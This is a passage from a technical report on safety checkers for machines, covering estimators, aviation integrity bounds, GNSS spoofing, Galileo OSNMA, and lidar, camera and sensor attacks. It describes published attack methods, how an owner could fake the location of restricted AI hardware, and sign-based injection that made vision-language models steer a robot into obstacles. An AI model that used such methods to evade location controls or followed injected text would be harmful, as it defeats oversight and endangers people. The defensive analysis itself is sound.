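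No shape was best on every problem. The ellipsoid was best on the easiest problem and useless on the strongly nonlinear one. Intervals, the crudest shape, performed best with 30 tanks, partly because this estimator cuts each interval into five slices and predicts them separately. Only three of the 14 estimators completed all 100 steps on that problem, and one of those took 1.26 s per step although a new reading arrived every 0.5 s. Many of the others failed because their sets grew until they included negative water levels, for which the equations have no meaning. This kind of failure is inconvenient for a checker but visible, because the checker loses its state set and can refuse the command.

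The method can run on modest hardware when the model is simple. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (Robbins, Siefert and Pangborn, 2025) reports a test on a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. The robot updated its set ten times a second, and each update typically took 8.6 ms. At every tenth update, the robot also replaced the set with a simpler box, which typically took another 50 ms and never more than 70 ms. The true position, measured by motion-capture cameras, lay inside the set at all 400 steps.

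That result depends on the bounds Robbins and colleagues chose. They added random noise to the position readings but cut it off at two standard deviations, so the test contained none of the rare large errors that a real satellite receiver can produce. They estimated the bounds on acceleration error by inspecting recorded data.

More complex set computations can take too long. In *Shared Situational Awareness Using Hybrid Zonotopes with Confidence Metric* (2025), several vehicles combine what they know about a pedestrian whom one of them cannot see. The sets may consist of separate pieces, and an update in MATLAB took 0.281 s on average, longer than the simulation's 0.1 s time step. A faster C++ version can keep up. An estimator in *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026) needed up to 1.16 s to compute a box containing a two-dimensional position from measured distances.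 A car at 20 m/s would travel 23 m in that time.

### Interval observers

An interval observer avoids intersections. It updates a lower and an upper bound for each quantity with two equations that run side by side. Let the state x and the reading y follow

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + wₖ and yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ,

where the disturbance w lies between w_min and w_max and the sensor error v is at most V in size. The lower bound l and the upper bound u then follow

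lₖ₊₁ = (A − LC)lₖ + Lyₖ − |L|V + w_min

uₖ₊₁ = (A − LC)uₖ + Lyₖ + |L|V + w_max.

The matrix L is the gain, which determines how strongly a reading corrects the bounds, and |L| contains the absolute values of its entries. Subtracting the true state from the upper bound gives

uₖ₊₁ − xₖ₊₁ = (A − LC)(uₖ − xₖ) + (|L|V + Lvₖ) + (w_max − wₖ).

The last two terms cannot be negative. If A − LC has no negative entries, the first term cannot be negative either, so an upper bound that starts above the true state stays above it. The same argument holds for the lower bound. All eigenvalues of A − LC must also have magnitude less than 1 to keep the bounds from drifting further and further apart. *Systematic interval observer design for linear systems* (2024) shows that in continuous time, only the off-diagonal entries have to be nonnegative, and the eigenvalues need negative real parts.

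No gain L meets both conditions directly, even for a car at constant speed. If the state consists of position and speed, and position is read every 0.5 s, the entry of A − LC that carries the speed forward is 1 for every gain. A matrix with no negative entries and a 1 on its diagonal always has an eigenvalue of at least 1. Yet two exact position readings would be enough to work out the speed. *Synthesis of Interval Observers for Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems* (2020) notes the general problem that readings with enough information for an ordinary estimator do not guarantee a suitable gain for an interval observer.

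The usual remedy is to bound other quantities and convert the result back, as in *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026). For the car, with position p and speed v, the gain L = (1.1, 0.2) works if the observer tracks p − 0.5v and p − 5v, the car's positions half a second and five seconds ago. With a sensor error of up to 1.5 m and no disturbances, the observer eventually bounds the present position to within 1.83 m. A gain of (0.9, 0.4), which corresponds to positions 1 and 1.25 seconds ago, also satisfies the conditions, but extrapolating from two points so close together gives an error bound of 13.5 m.

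Interval observers do not detect false readings by themselves. The term Lyₖ is the same in both equations, so it cancels when one subtracts the lower bound from the upper. The distance between the bounds therefore does not depend on the readings, and the bounds never cross. An impossible reading of 111 m would only shift both of them, so designers have to add a separate test of whether each reading is compatible with the current bounds.

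### Protection levels in aviation

Aircraft already use calculated error bounds when they land with satellite navigation, but these bounds are probabilistic. The receiver continuously computes a protection level, a distance that the position error should almost never exceed without a warning. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the largest error that the operation can tolerate, the aircraft may not use satellite guidance for that approach, even if the actual error is tiny.

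Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the pilot receives no warning in time. For approaches that use satellite guidance down to 200 feet, the textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* gives an alert limit of 35 m vertically and 40 m horizontally, a warning time of at most 6 seconds, and an integrity risk of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 m and there were no faults, a protection level with a risk of 10⁻⁷ would be about 5.3 standard deviations, or 16 m.

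Satellites sometimes fail, so the calculation also includes faults. For the normal case and each listed fault, it multiplies the probability of the case by the chance that the case causes a dangerous error without a warning, then adds the results. A fault with a probability of 10⁻⁵ that escapes detection one time in a hundred would contribute only 10⁻⁷.

To detect faults, the receiver compares the position it calculates from all satellites with positions it calculates after leaving some out. A large difference suggests that one of the omitted satellites is faulty. The comparison cannot reveal a fault that shifts all the measurements consistently. *Advanced RAIM* calls faults that affect several satellites of one system at once "wide faults". In the worst case, these look like a real change of position. Russia's GLONASS has had two wide faults. In one, an adjustment left some satellites on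 a different clock reference from the rest.

The protection level depends on estimates of how often faults occur. In *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, Walter, Blanch and colleagues (2019) report a specified GPS rate of 10⁻⁵ faults per satellite per hour. Multiplying the rate by the average time until users learn of a fault gives the probability that a satellite is faulty at any moment. Because faults are rare, the observed rate may understate the true one, so Walter and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

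The probability of a wide fault is harder to estimate. Walter and colleagues accept a value of zero for GPS when it guides aircraft only horizontally, because regulators certified existing receivers on that assumption and airlines have used them for over 20 years. They reject zero for vertical guidance, where a misleading position is more dangerous. An example presented at an International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) symposium used probabilities of 10⁻⁴ for wide faults and 10⁻⁵ for single-satellite faults.

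WAAS is a US system that broadcasts corrections and error bounds for GPS. According to the *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, no error has exceeded its protection level long enough to count as hazardous since public service began in August 2000. From October to December 2025, the 95th percentile of vertical error ranged from 0.8 to 1.7 m across sites in the continental United States, while the 99th percentile of the vertical protection level ranged from 20 to 31 m. At every site, the protection level was at least 2.97 times the error when the error was largest.

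This is strong evidence that the bounds are cautious, but it does not by itself confirm a risk as small as 2 × 10⁻⁷. Twenty-five years of data from one receiver cover about 5.3 million 150-second approaches. If none of them shows a hazardous error and the approaches are independent, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. The FAA has dozens of sites, but they share the same satellites and corrections, so their records are not independent evidence.

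Caution also reduces availability. Solar storms disturb the upper atmosphere and delay the signals unpredictably, so WAAS widens its bounds. In the same three months, guidance down to 200 feet was available 98.93% of the time at Barrow in Alaska and 100% in Atlanta. On a disturbed day in April 2026, vertical protection levels in India's system GAGAN peaked near 200 m, according to Coordinates' *GNSS SBAS constellation specific monthly analysis summary April 2026* (2026). A better model of the errors can recover some of this availability. In *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025), a standard method produced vertical protection levels above 60 m because it covered occasional large errors with a very wide bell curve. A method that fits such errors more closely kept the levels below 40 m.

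Engineers are adapting protection levels to road vehicles, where buildings block and reflect satellite signals. The receiver in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) combines these signals with motion sensors, but its protection levels don't account for motion sensor faults. Its tests are also too short to establish the tiny risk in its specification. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) warns that a calculated risk matches the real one only if the assumed errors, correlations and fault probabilities match those in actual operation.

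Fault history does not show how often someone will transmit false satellite signals or how large an error they will choose, so a calculation based on it does not apply to attacks. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026) therefore bounds clock error under attack only on the condition that a separate monitor detects the attack, and it does not assign a probability to that detection.

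## False satellite positions and signed navigation signals

Protection levels account for satellite faults but not for counterfeit signals, so a machine that relies on a satellite position can be many kilometres outside its state set while every satellite is working correctly. Europe's navigation system, Galileo, now signs part of its broadcast so that receivers can recognise forged data. But a receiver also uses the signals' arrival times to calculate its position, and the signature does not cover those.

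### Position from arrival times

Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts its orbit and the time of transmission. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. An error of one microsecond changes the distance by 300 m, and the receiver's own clock is not nearly accurate enough, so the receiver has to calculate its clock error as well. For satellite j at position xⱼ, the measured distance, or pseudorange, is

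ρⱼ = ‖x − xⱼ‖ + cb,

where x is the receiver's position, b its clock error and c the speed of light. The three coordinates and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

In a simplified case, a receiver lies somewhere on an east–west line, with one satellite beyond each end. If the eastern signal arrives 1 microsecond late, its pseudorange grows by 300 m. The equations then give a position 150 m too far west and a clock error off by half a microsecond. This wrong answer fits both measurements exactly, so the residuals are zero. If both signals arrive 1 microsecond late, the position is still correct and only the clock is wrong.

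Civilian signals are easy to imitate because their format is public, including the spreading code, a fixed pattern of pulses that a receiver uses to recognise each satellite. They are also extremely weak. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues, 2022) gives their typical strength on the ground as −127.5 dBm, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, and reports that equipment costing less than $100 can imitate them convincingly.

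Interference takes three main forms:

- Jamming drowns the satellite signals in stronger radio noise. The receiver loses its position, and a checker can respond by refusing commands.
- Spoofing with generated signals gives the receiver imitations that lead to a position of the attacker's choice.
- Relaying picks up genuine signals and retransmits them with a delay. The receiver then computes the position of the relay's antenna, or another position if the attacker delays each satellite's signal by a different amount.

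Relaying is also a kind of spoofing, because the receiver works normally but reports a false position. The checker may then get a small, plausible state set that does not contain the machine's true state.

### From a yacht to thousands of ships

In June 2013 a team led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas tested spoofing on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65 m yacht, with its master's consent. The yacht was about 30 miles off Italy, sailing from Monaco to Rhodes, according to UT Austin. Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* reported that the false signals led the yacht hundreds of yards off course, but no alarm sounded and the monitors on board showed no change of course. If the displayed position drifts left, a crew or autopilot that follows it steers right, and the display then shows the ship back on its planned line.

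The same group had earlier taken control of a hovering drone and made it dive towards the ground, according to The Daily Texan's *UT researchers hack yacht's GPS system* (2013). The drone's autopilot was correcting for a movement that had not happened.

Interference is now common outside experiments. According to ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026), more than 10,000 ships reportedly suffered malicious interference in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that ICAO recorded 36,253 aviation interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, and that a separate working group estimated that 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in a single month. Some totals combine jamming and spoofing, so they do not measure how often receivers reported false positions. But when Galileo's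 signatures became operational in July 2025, Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* described daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres, especially around the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

The problem continued in 2026 and also occurred outside those regions. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident on 29 January involving seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach. On 9 November, interference affected aviation in the Netherlands. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation, attributes it to a probable Russian naval ship in *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026). *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) explains that Boeing now records the symptoms of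 interference on its aircraft and where they occur.

### How Galileo signs its data

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) covers the satellites' orbits, clock corrections, status flags, corrections for the upper atmosphere, and the parameters that convert Galileo time to other time scales (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2025, *Galileo OSNMA*).

The satellites have only 40 bits every two seconds for all this, or 20 bits per second. An ordinary 512-bit digital signature would take about 26 seconds to transmit and would cover only one set of data. Galileo therefore uses short codes, called tags, and releases the key to each tag later:

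1. Galileo prepares a long chain of secret keys in advance. It computes each key from the next with a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse: Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁). It then uses the keys in the order K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on, so that a released key does not reveal later ones.
2. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data and then a 40-bit tag, which Galileo has computed from the data and a key that is still secret.
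3. About 30 seconds later, the satellites broadcast the key.
4. The receiver hashes this key repeatedly until it arrives at a key it has already verified. The chain's starting point, the root key, carries an ordinary digital signature, which the receiver checks with Galileo's public key.
5. The receiver computes the tag from the data and the released key. If the result matches the tag it received earlier, the data is authentic.

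A forger who guesses a tag before the key is public has about a one in a trillion chance of guessing correctly. Only some satellites transmit tags, but those tags also authenticate data from other satellites.

Once a key is public, anyone can compute a valid tag for any data. A tag therefore authenticates data only if it arrived before its key was released, and the receiver needs a trustworthy clock to check that. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) allow the receiver's clock an uncertainty of at most 15 seconds relative to Galileo time. The limit is 165 seconds for tags whose keys come five minutes later than usual. A receiver with a less certain clock must not use OSNMA.

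*Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when an attacker controls a receiver's clock. Many receivers get the time from the internet or from the computer they are connected to. The researchers set this time back and transmitted signals that matched it. One commercial receiver accepted signals that were 150 seconds old, and another accepted signals more than two days old. The second receiver also accepted forged signals for four arbitrary locations around the world, each time computing an altitude within 8 m of the target. The forgeries passed all the cryptographic checks because they used keys that Galileo had already released.

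In these laboratory tests, forgery worked reliably only within 4 m of the transmitter, although stronger equipment would reach further. Wang and colleagues recommend authenticated internet time, protected commands for setting the clock, and a rule that rejects implausible backward jumps. An internal clock avoids dependence on outside sources. One that drifts by one part in a million takes about 170 days to be off by 15 seconds. But the receiver cannot safely reset this clock from the satellite signals, because OSNMA does not authenticate the time the receiver computes from them.

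OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Several manufacturers have built it into their receivers, and new trucks and buses in the EU have needed tachographs with OSNMA since December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). But the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) permits only uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems complement the service. The EU does not certify receivers for OSNMA.

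Buildings also interrupt authentication. In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy authenticated the data 99.87% of the time with a rooftop antenna in Calgary, but less than 79% of the time while driving among tall buildings downtown. The gaps may be tolerable, since a receiver can keep using orbit data for hours after authenticating it.

### Genuine data from the wrong place

The European Union's guidelines state that a position computed from authenticated data "cannot be considered authenticated", because nobody has verified the distances. In the east–west example, a relay can delay the eastern signal by a microsecond without changing its message, so the tag still matches but the position is 150 m off.

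Motallebighomi and colleagues built a system that received genuine GPS signals near the target, delayed each satellite's signal by a different amount and retransmitted the messages unchanged. A commercial receiver reported positions up to about 4,000 km from its true location. The researchers could also simulate movement, including a 2.43 km path around a reservoir several kilometres away. The system processed the signals in less than 24 milliseconds, while OSNMA tolerates a clock uncertainty of 15 seconds.

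Their receivers did not verify OSNMA and had no other defences against spoofing, so the experiment alone doesn't show that a modern receiver would accept the false position. Pirsiavash and colleagues provide that evidence from their September 2023 tests of a receiver with OSNMA at Jammertest, an event in Norway where the organisers broadcast real interference. OSNMA exposed the forged messages. But in a relaying test, the organisers jammed the genuine signals and then broadcast relayed ones. The receiver computed a false position, and OSNMA reported the data as authentic whenever enough of it arrived for a check.

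OSNMA had worked correctly, since the data did come from Galileo. It supports a certificate's premise that the orbits and clock corrections are genuine, but the proof requires a premise that the vehicle is at the computed position.

### Authenticating the signal itself

Chimera, a scheme developed for GPS, also protects the distance measurement. The satellite replaces small parts of its public spreading code with secret markers. The receiver records the signal, obtains the key shortly afterwards and checks whether the markers are in the right places in the recording. A spoofer who generates signals in advance does not know the markers.

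*Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026) describes two ways to deliver the keys. The fast channel sends them over the internet, and each key covers 1.5 or 6 seconds of signal in the current experiment. The slow channel sends the necessary information through the satellite signal, which takes minutes. The experiment runs on NTS-3, a US test satellite that launched in August 2025.

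Galileo is testing a similar service, the Signal Authentication Service. Receivers download encrypted sections of a secret spreading code in advance, then record the satellite signal. When Galileo releases the right OSNMA key, they decrypt the sections and look for them in the recording.

| Service | What it authenticates | When the receiver can check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSNMA | Navigation data | About 30 seconds later, or 5.5 minutes for tags with late keys | Operational since July 2025 |
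| Galileo Signal Authentication Service | Distance measurements | After the release of an OSNMA key | In testing; initial service planned for after 2027 |
| Chimera | Navigation data and distance measurements | Seconds later over the internet, minutes later by satellite | Experimental; an adapted version proposed for GPS |

GPS has no published date for civilian signal authentication. *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise* (Hansen and Skalski, 2026) outlines a two-part US plan. The newer civilian signals would carry authentication for both data and distances, and a separate channel would authenticate the data in existing messages.

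The delay matters more for distance measurements than for orbit data. A car at 20 m/s travels 120 m if confirmation takes six seconds, and 3.6 km if a slow-channel check takes three minutes. The checker would have to start from the last confirmed position and use other sensors to calculate how far the car has moved since.

An attacker can also relay signed signals. The system that Motallebighomi and colleagues built regenerates each signal from its public code, so its output would lack Chimera's markers and fail the check. But they note that directional antennas can separate the original signals, which an attacker could then delay individually. A simpler relay passes on everything that one antenna receives, including the markers, and the receiver then computes the position of that antenna. This relay can be detected only by the delay it adds equally to every signal, and a clock accurate to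 a few seconds cannot detect a delay of milliseconds.

### Checks inside the receiver

A relayed signal takes a longer path than the direct one, so it normally arrives later. A receiver that still picks up the genuine signals can look for the earlier copy. The European Union's guidelines recommend this check and several others. The receiver can watch for abnormal signal power and sudden jumps in position or time. With several antennas, it can also measure where the signals come from, since false signals from one transmitter share a direction while genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky.

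OSNMA's unpredictable tags make relaying harder. A spoofer who wants to avoid a noticeable delay must estimate each bit almost as it arrives, which slightly distorts the signal. Seco-Granados, Gómez-Casco and colleagues propose a detector for this distortion in *Detection of Replay Attacks to GNSS based on Partial Correlations* (2020). The detector is meant for receivers that are already tracking genuine signals with a fairly clear view of the sky.

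Motion sensors and wheel sensors provide a further but limited check. If wheel sensors measure a vehicle's speed to within 0.5 m/s, a false position that drifts away from the true one at 0.4 m/s is consistent with them, and after ten minutes it is 240 m off. Faster drift would leave no position consistent with both the satellite signals and the wheel sensors, so the checker would detect the error.

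### When the owner is the deceiver

Most of these defences assume that the receiver's owner wants the true position, but an owner may want a false one when a machine is allowed to act only in certain places. Suppose a drone's checker blocks flight within 5 km of a runway, and the proof must show that every position in the drone's state set lies outside this circle. The drone is 3 km from the runway, but its owner feeds it signals for a place 8 km from it. With an error bound of 10 m, the check passes. Widening the bound would not solve the problem, because a bound that covered errors of 4,000 km, as in the relaying experiment, would forbid flight across most of a continent.

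The owner has several advantages over a stranger. The owner can put the transmitter right next to the antenna, so range is no obstacle, and can shield the antenna from the sky, which blocks the genuine signals that the receiver would need for comparison. If the receiver starts up under false signals, no sudden jump occurs. If it takes the time from a computer that the owner controls, the clock attack by Wang and colleagues also becomes easier. A tamper-resistant receiver with its own clock would prevent that attack, but sealing the electronics does not stop false radio signals from reaching the antenna.

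The deception is harder in flight because the autopilot steers by the same position, so the false position has to follow the drone's real movements. Otherwise the drone corrects for errors that do not exist, as the hovering drone did when Humphreys's team sent it into a dive. The owner would have to keep the false position at the same distance and direction from the true one throughout the flight. This constant offset would also agree with the motion sensors, which measure changes in movement, not location. The published relaying tests did not attempt this with a flying drone. A pilot who steers by hand depends less on the satellite position, so the false position then mainly has to satisfy the checker.

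The designers also have to decide what the drone does when it has no position. If it can still fly, the owner can defeat the no-fly zone by blocking the antenna. Forbidding takeoff prevents this, but it lets a jammer ground every drone nearby. A drone already in the air needs a fallback such as landing, which may be dangerous over a road or a crowd. A stranger could also force an honest owner's drone to land by transmitting false satellite signals that place it inside the zone.

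A no-fly zone based on satellite navigation works well against mistakes by honest pilots. To enforce the zone against a determined owner, the checker needs evidence that the owner cannot easily control, such as ground radar tracking.

A false position is easier to fake for the AI hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro want to restrict to permitted places than for a drone, because a computer in a building does not move and its owner needs only one constant position. A relay with its antenna in a permitted place could supply that position along with authentic OSNMA data. A trusted station could set an upper limit on its distance from the computer without using satellites, by timing the computer's response to a message.

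## Deceiving lidar, cameras and motion sensors

A satellite receiver gives a vehicle's position but not its distance from nearby objects, so cars and drones measure their surroundings with lidar and cameras. They track their own movement between those readings with accelerometers and gyroscopes. Each of these sensors detects a physical effect, and its reading is correct only if the effect has the assumed cause. An attacker who produces the effect in another way can make a working sensor report a false state.

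### False approval and false refusal

A false state can cause the checker to approve an unsafe command (a false approval) or refuse a safe one (a false refusal). In the braking example, a sensor that reported a 25 m gap as 30 m caused a false approval. If the road is clear and an attacker makes an obstacle appear 15 m ahead, the checker refuses every command, and the fallback brakes the car as hard as it can.

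A certificate's conclusion is untrue only when it falsely approves an action. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, a survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes a version of false approval in robots whose safety check is a world model, a network that predicts an action's consequences. A confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look certified.

A false refusal doesn't invalidate the proof, but it can still hurt people. If a car brakes hard for no reason on a motorway, the vehicle behind may run into it. Repeated false refusals can also keep a machine from working at all, as jamming can do to drones.

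### Injected and removed lidar returns

Lidar fires short laser pulses in many directions and times the echoes. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means the light travelled 60 m, so the object is 30 m away. Each echo becomes a point, and thousands of points form a point cloud, a picture of the surroundings. The distance calculation assumes that the light arriving at the sensor is the echo of the pulse it just sent.

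An attacker can aim a laser at the lidar and send a stronger pulse that creates a false point. The pulse's timing determines where the point appears along the beam. If the attacker waits for the lidar's pulse before responding, the false point cannot be closer to the lidar than the attacker is, because light takes time to cover the distance. To place it closer, the attacker must predict when the lidar will fire.

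An attacker can remove an object in much the same way, because the false pulse replaces the real echo. The attacker can shift the object's points so close to the lidar that it discards them, or scatter them at random with a rapid stream of pulses, which requires no prediction. If the pulses arrive a microsecond apart, each affected point lands somewhere between 0 and 150 m, and the object's shape disappears.

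Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured both attacks on nine lidar models. From up to 10 m away, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, an older model that nearly all previous studies had used. A nearby car produces about 2,000 points, so they could draw a complete car without needing to exploit a weakness in the perception system. Each point was off by about 10 cm, and the whole shape jumped by about 35 cm between scans.

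The VLP-16 was also the only model on which they could choose the shape. Newer lidars vary the time between pulses at random, and an error of a tenth of a microsecond in predicting when a pulse will fire moves the false point by 15 m. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar sends pairs of pulses with a varying interval and ignores echoes with the wrong interval. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, not to keep out attackers.

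Random timing makes injection much harder. Sato and colleagues added the measured errors to recorded scans and tested five network designs trained on the same data. Each network detected the phantom car in at least 80% of cases when the timing was predictable, but in an average of 34% or less when it was random.

Removal attacks were more robust. In a test with real vehicles, a stream of pulses hid five cars from a network in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, for more than 10 seconds. In a simulation, a car then drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary one. When the attack began at least 18 m away, the car crashed in all ten runs with three of the four lidars tested, including one with random timing. It never crashed with the fourth, the XT32, which uses fingerprinting.

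### Lidar attacks on a moving car

It is difficult to keep a laser aimed at a small sensor on the roof of a moving vehicle. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on malware hidden inside lidars, lists precise aiming and continuous contact among the main limits of attacks from outside the sensor. Earlier physical tests had reached speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of at most 15 m.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a device that tracks the lidar's laser light with an infrared camera and aims automatically. They tested it on a private road, where a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing 2 m beside the lane. The attack began from about 110 m away.

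The Livox Horizon lidar used random timing, and the Hesai AT128 lidar used fingerprinting. Against the AT128, the researchers sent pulses at a higher rate so that more of them would match the fingerprint by chance. The table shows how often the perception system missed the pedestrian, with the attack results measured at 60 km/h.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
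|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

In the Horizon result, a pedestrian who appears at about 20 m appears too late for the car to stop, because braking from 60 km/h takes about that distance even without any reaction time. The AT128 result is harder to interpret at short range. Between 20 and 30 m the attack made no difference, because the system missed the pedestrian about half the time even without it.

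The researchers also attacked a self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car. Under the removal attack, it drove into the inflatable car at a test speed of up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a nonexistent wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. This vehicle used an older lidar, so no test combined a new lidar, high speed and a self-driving car. The attack would probably still work under those conditions, since speed had no visible effect on the success rate.

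### False positions and mirrors

Many vehicles also use lidar to find their own position by looking for the place on a map where the current scan fits best, and false points can shift that place. In experiments with ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced position errors of more than 4.2 m, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular localisation algorithms. If the estimate places a car 4 m to the left of its true position, the checker may refuse the command to stay in the lane and approve a turn to the right that takes the car off the road.

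Places with many distinctive features are harder to attack, because the genuine points outweigh the false ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate in cities and indoors by using false points that move from scan to scan. They also found that comparing against the vehicle's motion sensors detects the attack and reduces the position error. A slow enough drift would still look normal, as with false satellite positions.

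A mirror deceives lidar without any electronics. The distance calculation assumes that light travels straight to an object and back, but a mirror redirects it. The lidar then places the reflected object behind the mirror, where there may be nothing, and can miss a real object that the mirror covers. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) confirmed both effects in controlled experiments and used the measurements to simulate attacks on cars. Random timing and fingerprints don't prevent these attacks, because the lidar receives its own pulses.

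Attackers can also bypass the optics. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*, used electromagnetic interference to manipulate the output of the lidar's electronics.

### Interference with cameras

A camera measures how much light reaches each pixel during the exposure. Its image supports a statement about the road only if that light comes from the scene and is within the range the camera can record. A laser or strong lamp can saturate the pixels, and some cameras record infrared light that people cannot see. Many cameras read an image row by row, so a rapidly flickering lamp can cover it in stripes.

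In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences. They found that attacks with light are difficult to aim and work less well when the object is close, because the object then fills more of the image. Light can also deceive small drones, which often measure sideways drift with a camera pointed at the ground. Projected light can add features that seem to stand still, so the drone drifts without correcting for it.

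A checker should refuse an actuator command when the camera it relies on is blinded. If the software treats "no obstacle detected" as "no obstacle", the checker will approve the command instead, but this design mistake is avoidable.

### Patches, umbrellas and signs

A different kind of attack alters the scene, which the camera records accurately but the perception system misinterprets. Researchers have done this with printed patches, projected images and ordinary text.

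Results on research models can exaggerate the danger to commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial car models against patches designed to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that had proposed the attacks. But one method worked every time against a particular function of one car, so the overall rate understates the risk to some owners.

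The researchers suspect that memory explains much of the difference. Once these cars recognise a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it, so a patch has to hide the sign every time the car might recognise it. If a patch works 90% of the time and the car has ten independent chances to recognise the sign, the sign stays hidden in only about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs, which need to succeed only once. Over the same ten chances, a fake that works 10% of the time would succeed in about 65% of cases. For a stop sign, memory therefore makes false approval harder to cause and false refusal easier.

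A patterned umbrella can make a drone that is following a person fly too close. Such drones often judge distance by the size of a box that the perception system draws around the person. If the pattern halves the height of the box, a drone 10 m away calculates a distance of 20 m and moves closer until the box returns to its original size, at a true distance of 5 m. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) always succeeded in pulling in a drone they had built, whose tracking network they knew. The umbrella also worked without such knowledge on three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI NEO and HoverAir X1, and the researchers demonstrated captures and crashes.

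Robots that use vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, may also follow instructions on written signs. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed an obstacle in front of a small robotic vehicle and gave two models photos from its camera, asking what the vehicle should do. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly told the vehicle to proceed in 4% of cases. An optimised sign reading "proceed onward", or similar text, raised this to 88% when placed on the obstacle and 93% when placed nearby. For the open model InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42% respectively. GPT-4o's output sometimes mentioned a possible collision but still told the vehicle to proceed. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these rates may not apply to current models.

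A certificate would stop this command if the checker measured the gap with another sensor, because the sign changes the planner's choice but not the distance to the obstacle. That protection is lost when the same model also supplies the state premise. In a simulated emergency landing by Burbano and colleagues, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign reading "safe to land" on the other one. After that, it chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. If the proof had taken "this roof is clear" from the model, the landing would have passed the check.

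A robot that ignored text would miss the signs road workers use to direct traffic. Burbano and colleagues point out that authenticating every instruction is also unrealistic on a public street, where a robot cannot identify in advance the people who may legitimately direct it.

### Sound and motion sensors

An accelerometer in a phone or drone contains a tiny mass on springs and measures how far the mass moves when the device accelerates. A gyroscope keeps a similar mass vibrating and measures how strongly it swings sideways when the device turns. Both rely on the mass responding only to the device's movement, but sound can also push the mass, especially at its resonant frequency, where it swings most easily.

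The mass then vibrates thousands of times a second, far faster than a vehicle manoeuvres. Digital sampling can hide this vibration. If the mass vibrates 5,000 times a second and the electronics take 1,000 samples a second, every sample is taken when the mass is at the same point of its swing, so the readings show a constant acceleration although the device is standing still. At 5,001 vibrations a second, they show a slow back-and-forth movement that repeats once per second.

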